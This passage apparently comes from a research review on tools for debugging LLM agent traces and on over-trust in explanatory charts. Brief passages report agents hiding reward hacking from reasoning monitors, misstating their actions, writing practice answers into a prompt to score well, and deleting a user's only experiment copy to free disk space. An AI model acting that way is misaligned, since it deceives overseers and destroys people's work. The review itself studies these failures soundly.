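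The reasoning text in a trace may not fully explain the model's behavior. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained against monitors of their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking.

An agent's stated reasoning can also fail to match its action. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen.

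### Repairing one run

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for debugging teams of language-model agents that work by sending each other messages. In one test, the agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519, but the agents gave a wrong one after 71 messages.

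1. **Find the first wrong step.** The Web Surfer, the agent that operates the browser, reached the right page but misread the table. Just before that, the Orchestrator, which plans the work, had asked it to find the player and report his at bats, without telling it to sort the table. The Web Surfer made the visible mistake, but the vague instruction is easier to change.
2. **Rewind.** AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message, including the web page the Web Surfer had open and its position on that page. The developer picks a message, and the tool restores the agents to roughly where they were. It can't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email an agent has already sent.
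3. **Edit the message.** The developer replaces the instruction with a more precise one: sort the table by walks in decreasing order, then report the at bats in the first row.
4. **Rerun and compare.** The new run appears as a second column beside the first in an overview chart, which shows where the two runs diverge.

Because a better result after one rerun may be luck, the developer should rerun both the old and new messages several times.

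### What people achieved with AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues tested diagnosis and repair on separate groups. In the first part, six people at Microsoft (four graduate students and two research scientists) looked for errors in two failed runs. Each person used the full tool for one run and a version without rewinding or the overview chart for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and knew the correct answers.

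Five of the six participants preferred the full tool, but the researchers found the error descriptions equally good with both versions. Even with the tool, participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits.

In the second part, eight other people from the company had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. All had experience with language models, though two had never developed an agent. They received a list of the errors the first group had found, so they did not have to diagnose the run from scratch.

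The eight participants made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Only two participants got the right answer, one by telling the agents to use code instead of searching the web and the other by telling them to sort the table first. Even so, the group rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average.

Nobody in this part used a different tool, so the result doesn't show whether AGDebugger helped people repair runs. The two successes could be luck. Epperson and colleagues say the agents consistently failed these questions, but they don't give a success rate for unedited reruns. If that rate were one in ten, eight people who each made three edits that had no effect would still average about two successes between them. The true rate may be much lower, and a few dozen unedited reruns would have shown whether it was.

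Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. The researchers suggest that late edits have less effect because all the earlier messages remain in the model's input. This is plausible, but two successes are too few to establish it.

Knowing how the agents worked also helped. Some participants told the Web Surfer to visit three websites before replying, but it could handle only one action per instruction. The message box showed no warning about this limit. Non-expert developers would probably make this kind of mistake more often.

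### Finding bugs with AgentStepper

Hutter and Pradel's AgentStepper shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent's code and the model, and the other between the code and its tools. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and a separate panel lists every change to the files.

Twelve people took part, half of them bachelor's or master's students in computer science and half PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six read the ordinary log files in a code editor. They first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit. They then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the code of other agents. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from the bug tasks because that person already knew both agents.

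| Measure | Log files | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The tool barely changed the scores for interpreting a run, which the paper calls means in one place and medians in another. It had a much larger effect on finding bugs and on frustration.

Hutter and Pradel report the difference as statistically significant for both bugs, but the counts don't support this. For each bug, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with AgentStepper. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.24 for each bug. Pooling the two bugs gives p = 0.07, and even that assumes each person's two attempts are independent.

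There is still good reason to think AgentStepper helped with one of the bugs, in which the agent's editing tool reported success without having changed the code. AgentStepper's users could see from its list of file changes that the files were the same as before. This was very hard to tell from the log, which showed the success message.

On the 14 questions, people using AgentStepper scored only three points higher than the other group, but they rated their own performance significantly better and reported significantly less effort. Feeling successful is therefore weak evidence that someone understood a run.

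The participants worked from finished runs and only had to describe the bugs. The study therefore didn't test AgentStepper's controls for pausing a run and editing its messages, or whether the participants could fix the bugs.

### Looking up facts with AgentGUI

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a tool for watching and redirecting several agents at once. It draws the agents as workers in a pixel-art office and shows each one's actions, files and use of time. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about another run in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agents. Half the participants started with each tool.

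With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023) and got 93% right instead of 80% (p = 0.031). They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. Zhao and colleagues note that a score of 50% with the dashboard affected the accuracy result.

With AgentGUI, speed, accuracy and workload all improved, perhaps because the task was simpler. Each quiz told people where to find the relevant information, so it mainly tested how quickly they could look up facts, whereas a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which fact to look up. The clearest gain was on questions about how the agent had spent its time, which AgentGUI shows in a chart and the dashboard shows only as message timestamps.

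AgentGUI also lets a person interrupt an agent and redirect it, but Zhao and colleagues left testing this with people to future work.

### People who do not program

AGDebugger and AgentStepper are both designed for cases where a programmer is available. Connecting AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. Someone who built an agent with a no-code tool may have to diagnose similar failures without being able to read the code that the trace refers to.

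Studies with non-expert developers have mostly looked at building agents. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a pilot study with eight people, four of whom had little or no programming experience. They examined a ready-made gym assistant, created profiles for elderly and paraplegic users, and had the tool generate a version of the assistant for each profile. The study measured participants' opinions of the tool's usability and usefulness. Participants followed set instructions and had no failing agent to repair.

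*ALLOY* (2025) describes a test of a tool that builds a web agent's workflow from a user's demonstration. Its 12 participants were aged 20 to 24, and 11 had used web agents before. They built workflows by demonstration, by hand in a visual editor, or by writing a prompt for a single agent. After a demonstration, they tried a second, paired task to see whether the tool could adapt. The second task comes closer to testing whether a developer's work carries over to new tasks, but only the demonstration condition included it, so the design can't show whether demonstrated workflows adapt better than the others.

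There appears to be no published study in which non-programmers used a trace debugger to repair an agent.

### Does a repair carry over to new tasks?

Editing a message in AGDebugger, like steering the Cartpole agent, changes only the current run. To tune the agents, the developer would have to make a permanent change, such as adding a rule to the Orchestrator's standing prompt to sort tables before looking for the highest value. AGDebugger allows this, but none of the eight participants tried it. Their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking agents they didn't fully understand.

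An automated experiment with AgentGUI shows the same difference between repairing a run and tuning an agent. Zhao and colleagues asked small language models to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. If any files were missing, a larger model reviewed the work and told the agent what to correct. For one small model, a single review raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. This model often tried to save files to a location the system blocked, and it corrected the mistake after the review.

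The review rescued many runs, but the agent would still be prone to the same error in the next one. A developer who noticed the blocked location in a trace could add a sentence to the prompt, which might prevent the error. The experiment checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were correct, and it had no comparison in which the agent only received a reminder to check its work.

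A permanent change can also fit the known cases too closely. In an extreme example from AgentGUI's user study, an agent tasked with improving a prompt for answering medical questions wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. The prompt scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the test questions. A developer who keeps editing until one failed run succeeds risks a milder version of the same problem.

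The remedy is to compare the old and new versions of the agent on tasks that were not used in the repair. Even 50 tasks can be too few. If a new prompt raises an agent's true success rate from 60% to 70% and the developer tries each prompt on 50 tasks, the old prompt will still do at least as well about one time in six. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such set of tasks.

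Success rates also miss some kinds of harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. So developers have reason to inspect some successful traces too.

### Language models that read traces

A developer could instead ask a language model to find the errors. TRAIL is a benchmark for this, with 148 traces in which human annotators marked 841 errors. The traces come from agents that research questions on the web (GAIA) or fix software (SWE-bench). In 2025, the best model scored 11% on joint accuracy, the strictest measure, which requires both the right location and the right type of error.

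Sanayei and colleagues published newer results with GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026. They had the model read the whole trace in a single pass, and they also ran it inside their own tool, Sauron, which retrieves small parts of the trace and checks each claim against the original record.

| Method | GAIA: location found | GAIA: location and type | SWE-bench: location found | SWE-bench: location and type |
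|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The better method found more errors but still missed most of those in the software traces. It cost about $5.70 per trace, compared with $2.70 for a single pass. The scores measure the share of marked errors that a method finds, so they don't penalise false alarms, which would waste a developer's time.

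*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher joint accuracies on TRAIL, 62% on GAIA and 64% on SWE-bench. The researchers work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own evaluation tool. Their results can't be ranked against the other set because they define the score as the share of reported errors that match a marked one. If a trace has five errors and a tool correctly reports one and nothing else, it scores 100% by this definition and 20% by the other. Both groups find that a model does much better when it examines a trace in parts than when it reads everything at once.

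Finding only the first mistake is also hard. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the best of six large models located it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, though newer models have appeared since. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job did better. Using it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer-use tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. This improves results without tuning the agent, but requires running it several times per task.

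These scores don't show whether models read traces better than people do, because nobody appears to have tested both on the same traces under the same conditions. AgentStepper's users looked for one bug per run, while the task in TRAIL is to find every error.

The two could also work together. The automated method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) picks a step within five steps of the critical error 72.8% of the time. In those cases, a developer debugging a 250-step run could start with just 11 steps: the one picked and the five on either side. A useful experiment would show half the participants a suggested step, let everyone change the agent's prompt, and then test the changed agents on new tasks. Some of the suggestions should be wrong, since a developer who trusts a wrong one could spend the whole session repairing the wrong step.

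## Evidence on over-trust in visual summaries

A developer over-trusts an agent or a display when they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. A visual summary can cause this in four ways. It may misrepresent the model, for example by highlighting pixels that had no effect on the agent's choice. The developer may misread an accurate chart, for instance by taking a reward of 20 in the block game as proof that 20 blocks landed on the column. The summary may be accurate but incomplete, such as a handful of clips that miss a rare failure. Or the display may make the developer more confident regardless of what it shows.

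These problems need different solutions. A more faithful saliency map won't help someone who misreads it, and learning to read the maps won't help them find a failure that none of the clips show.

Most of the experiments on over-trust used predictive models that take one row of data, such as a person's age and job. Of the studies in this section, only Atrey, Clary and Jensen's study of saliency maps tested agents. The results for predictive models probably apply in part to agents, because developers use some of the same charts for both. But someone who watches a replay also sees what an agent's choices lead to, which may make some mistakes easier to notice.

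### Displays that misstate the model

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents. They found that the explanations were often subjective and that many could not be proved wrong. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what would happen if the game changed.

A developer who sees a saliency map of a Breakout agent highlight a gap in the bricks might conclude that the agent is aiming for the gap. If the developer is right, moving the gap to the other side of the screen should move both the highlight and the agent's shots. Atrey and colleagues made changes of this kind to test claims about Atari agents, using three types of saliency map. They concluded that the maps are better for forming hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

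A developer who can't edit the game could compare several explanations of the same model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for random forests, models made of many decision trees. The tool shows the results of three methods for scoring each input's contribution to a prediction, along with the number of decision rules that use each range of values. In a dataset on credit risk, all three methods agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules suggested the opposite effect. Someone who had looked at only one of the three methods would not have seen this conflict.

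The disagreement doesn't show which display is wrong. Agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, because two of the three methods estimate the same quantity and may agree for that reason alone. The rule counts can also mislead, because a rule that applies to very few cases counts as much as one that applies to thousands.

### What data scientists missed

People can draw the wrong conclusion even when the chart is accurate. In the first part of *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 people at a large technology company inspect a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants included machine-learning researchers, applied data scientists and interns. Six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so it is easy to plot. The other five used SHAP charts of a more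 complex model.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Suppose 300 people in the data really are 38 and 100 of them are high earners. Adding 240 more high earners raises their share of that age group from 33% to 63%. The model then learns that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid, and the age chart shows a spike.

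| Problem | People who noticed it (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 |

Almost everyone recognised the problem with old data, but the researchers had asked directly whether the model would still work today. For the four faults planted in the data, the 11 participants noticed a problem in 11 of 44 possible cases. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing, so even this low figure is generous.

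Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The researchers thought two others relied on the tools too little. One of these two had become sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, which seems reasonable.

The charts often failed to reveal faults, but everyone in this part worked with a tool, so the results don't show that the charts caused people to miss faults.

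Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, giving each a tutorial and charts from one of the two tools. One axis of every chart showed a score for how much an input contributed to the prediction. Only 5.6% could accurately explain this axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could on each of the other two chart types. About half misunderstood it completely, and many of them thought the score was the prediction itself.

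This was a demanding test, because someone can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. Participants' confidence also had some basis, since those who felt they understood the charts better answered multiple-choice questions about them more accurately (r = 0.49).

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing control group. They divided 119 machine-learning practitioners among five conditions: ordinary data-science code with no explanatory charts (the control), static charts from a GAM, static charts from SHAP, and two interactive dashboards. People with static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

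The researchers think this happens because people stop looking once they find a plausible answer. In their example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and a practitioner has to find a change that would make it predict that a 37-year-old survivor had died. Raising the passenger's age to 70 seems right, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but the prediction stays the same because the passenger was travelling first class. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 changes the prediction.

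People who used the interactive dashboards also settled for inaccurate answers and reported more mental effort. In a further analysis, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence, greater scepticism and lower usability ratings.

This experiment is the strongest evidence here that explanatory charts can make understanding worse, because it had a control group. It doesn't show whether the charts misled people or encouraged them to stop too soon. A developer could use the time saved to test the model, but the participants evidently didn't use it to check their answers.

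Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a related problem with models whose workings were fully visible. They asked crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) to estimate housing prices with a model's help. They varied how many inputs the model used and whether workers could see how it calculated its price. Workers could more easily predict what a model with few inputs would do, but neither fewer inputs nor visible workings made them more willing to follow the model. Those who could see its workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

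Suppose a model that prices apartments adds $200,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is far too high. Someone who sees only the price may notice the error, but someone who also sees the formula may check the arithmetic, find it correct and accept the price. A developer could make the same mistake with a reward function by checking that the terms add up without asking whether the total makes sense.

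No replication of the studies by Atrey, Poursabzi-Sangdeh or Kaur (2020) appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The 2024 experiment is the closest follow-up, and it has the same lead author as the study it extends.

### Clips that leave out the failures

A developer can understand every clip in a summary and still get the wrong impression of the agent. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of its episodes, and a tool picks five episodes at random to show the developer. The chance that all five are successes is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the clips include a failure only 4.9% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of clips n must satisfy:

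1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If a failure occurs in 1% of clips, a developer would need to watch at least 299 randomly chosen clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At ten seconds per clip, that would take about 50 minutes, and the developer would have to recognise the failure when it appeared. Someone who notices only half of all failures would need 598 clips to have the same chance of catching one.

Five successful clips are very weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails in 45% of its episodes would still produce five successes in a row about 5% of the time. Even 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

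Automatic selection can improve the odds of seeing a rare failure. HIGHLIGHTS might find one quickly if it happens at a moment the agent rates as critical, but it could miss a fault like the one in the block game. The calculation above applies only to random clips, so a developer can't use it to estimate a failure rate from automatically selected ones.

If a program can recognise the failure, such as a fallen pole, the developer should use it to count failures over thousands of episodes and watch clips to see how they happen. Developers still need clips to discover faults that nobody has thought to define, but a small random sample of clips will probably miss the rare ones.

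### Charts that make people more confident

In their 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues also tested whether people respond to what charts show or just to having them. They gave 97 of the 197 participants scrambled charts that made the least important inputs look the most important. These participants were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored what the charts showed. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and rated the model about as ready for use. Few people in either group expressed suspicion.

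Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a high readiness rating. The charts may not be the main reason, since the models were about 90% accurate on test data and some participants said they had relied on performance figures. Everyone who rated a model saw charts, so the survey can't show how ratings would differ without them.

The 11 people in the first part of the research gave some reasons for trusting the tools that had nothing to do with the model. One said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right."

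In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) compared the standard display of an AutoML tool with fuller versions of it. AutoML software chooses a model and its hyperparameters automatically. Twenty students with machine-learning experience looked at screenshots of the tool, which had produced four models for approving loans. Each student saw the standard display, which included accuracy scores and several charts, and one fuller version, which added either charts of the input data with written explanations or a diagram of how the software had created new inputs.

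| Measure | Standard display | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Willing to use one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The study can't show whether this extra trust was warranted. The researchers made the fuller versions by adding material to the standard one, which didn't make the models more accurate. The additions may have justified some trust, because seeing that the input data look sensible removes one reason to hesitate. But neither addition shows whether the model makes good loan decisions.

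To find out whether the additions created over-trust, the researchers would also have needed to test a faulty model. If the additions made students more willing to use both models, that would be over-trust, whereas an increase only for the sound model would mean the additions helped students tell the two apart.

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the model, so a chart can increase trust without making the model any more reliable. Research on trust often blurs this distinction. For example, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) used the two terms interchangeably in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a review of 200 papers on visualisation.

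Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo to separate the effect of a chart's information from the effect of simply having a chart. They asked 796 crowd workers to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. The right choice was the model trained on New York listings, and the other was trained on Los Angeles listings. Each worker saw bar charts of the inputs that mattered most to each model. The charts came from SHAP or from one of two simple linear models, ridge and lasso, except in the placebo condition, where the bars were random.

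| Source of the bars | Correct choices, 19 inputs | Correct choices, 27 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 inputs, people chose correctly more often with random bars than with real ones from ridge or lasso. Dinu and colleagues suggest that workers who saw random bars picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 inputs and six of the ten with 27, which closely matches the results.

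SHAP's 69.5% was about nine percentage points higher than the placebo's result, and with 19 inputs the improvement was only three points. Without the placebo, the 69.5% would look like an improvement of almost 20 points over guessing.

The researchers also tested whether findings from an earlier version of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' paper applied to a new task. Showing fewer inputs had no clear effect on how well people chose between the models, although it had made a model easier to predict in the earlier research.

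### What users can't report about themselves

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three experts, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data, about over-trust. After an introduction, each expert used XALIGN in a single session to examine a model that classified differences between weather simulations and observations. All three agreed that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

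They expected the tool to make them more careful, but their answers aren't evidence that it did, because people who over-trust a model don't know it. The data scientists who missed most of the planted faults were confident that they understood their charts. In the Ms. Pacman study, people were often confident about the wrong goal, and in the first TAC study most participants preferred a plot that added almost nothing to their accuracy.

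Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe their study as initial feedback and note that it had no comparison tool. A proper test would show people a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, with and without XALIGN. If the tool prevents over-trust, its users should accept fewer incorrect predictions without rejecting more of the correct ones.

### Plots that helped people judge reliability

Some displays do help people judge when to rely on a model. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, present a tool called RETRO-VIZ, which compares each new case with similar cases from the model's training data. It calculates a score:

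score = −(β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂)

Here d₁ is the average distance to the similar cases, and d₂ is the gap between the model's prediction and the outcomes in those cases. The setting β determines how much each counts and is normally 0.5. A score closer to zero suggests a more reliable prediction. For example, if the model predicts sales for a shop much larger than any in its training data, d₁ might be 0.8 and d₂ might be 0.2, giving a score of −0.5. An ordinary shop with both values at 0.1 would score −0.1.

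The researchers tested the score on 117 combinations of model and dataset. Predictions with lower scores tended to have larger errors in every combination, with an average correlation of −0.56.

They then showed plots without scores to 41 data scientists and analysts at a retail company. Each plot drew the new shop and its most similar neighbours as lines across parallel axes. For three pairs of plots, 93% to 98% of participants picked the more trustworthy prediction. When asked to explain why a prediction was or wasn't trustworthy, 68% to 83% gave the expected reason.

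These results are much better than those the surveyed data scientists achieved with SHAP and GAM charts, perhaps because the plots answer a simpler question, whether the model has learned from similar cases. However, the study counted a choice as correct if the participant picked the prediction with the better score, even if that prediction had the larger actual error. The study also had no comparison group working without the plots. In addition, 63% of participants agreed that a plot showed how accurate the prediction was, although it shows only how well the prediction fits the training data.

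A similar plot could warn a developer that an agent had entered an unfamiliar situation, but it would not reveal the fault in the block game, because the agent learned the wrong behaviour in situations it had met thousands of times.

The type of chart also matters. In the 2020 survey, people read GAM charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the GAM charts were scrambled than when the SHAP charts were.

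### Testing the remedies

Evidence that training reduces misreading is mixed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports an interview study in which ten machine-learning practitioners used an explanation tool. Most answered questions with it successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. The researchers concluded that even experienced users need well-designed tutorials. But everyone in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 research also had a tutorial, and very few could explain the score axis.

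Results also conflict on whether machine-learning experience reduces over-trust. In the 2020 survey, people with more experience read charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. In the 2024 experiment, neither experience nor a better understanding of the tools stopped people from settling for a plausible answer. Neither study tested people with no machine-learning background, so the risk for non-expert developers is unknown, though it seems unlikely to be lower.

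Showing uncertainty, for example by plotting several random seeds, can warn people not to rely on one result, but people can misuse this information too. The uncertainty chart in the Tetris study, which measures distance from familiar cases much as RETRO-VIZ does, drew more feedback from trainers but did not produce significantly better agents.

Asking for a prediction before the display appears should help with a different problem, that people easily explain away whatever they see. A data scientist who had written down that income should rise smoothly with age would have had more reason to question the spike at 38. After-action review uses this approach with agents. Predicting first could also limit a risk that one respondent raised in a survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, that people who steer training through visual displays may "fish" for the result they want. None of the studies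 of data scientists described here compared people who predicted first with people who didn't. The interactive dashboards in the 2024 experiment were also meant to encourage careful thinking and failed, but using a dashboard doesn't commit anyone to an answer that could be wrong.

Planted faults are the most direct way to measure over-trust, because the researcher knows what people should have noticed. In the 2020 study, planted faults revealed a problem that the confidence ratings had hidden. The study didn't test whether finding such faults makes people more careful afterwards.

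A development team could test its own display by planting faults. One person trains a sound agent and a faulty one, for instance by reversing the sign of a reward term in the faulty one, and a colleague uses the display to decide which is which. The sound agent is included because someone who distrusted every agent would otherwise seem to find every fault. A colleague who was guessing would get five such pairs right only about 3% of the time. The test requires a training run for each agent and covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.
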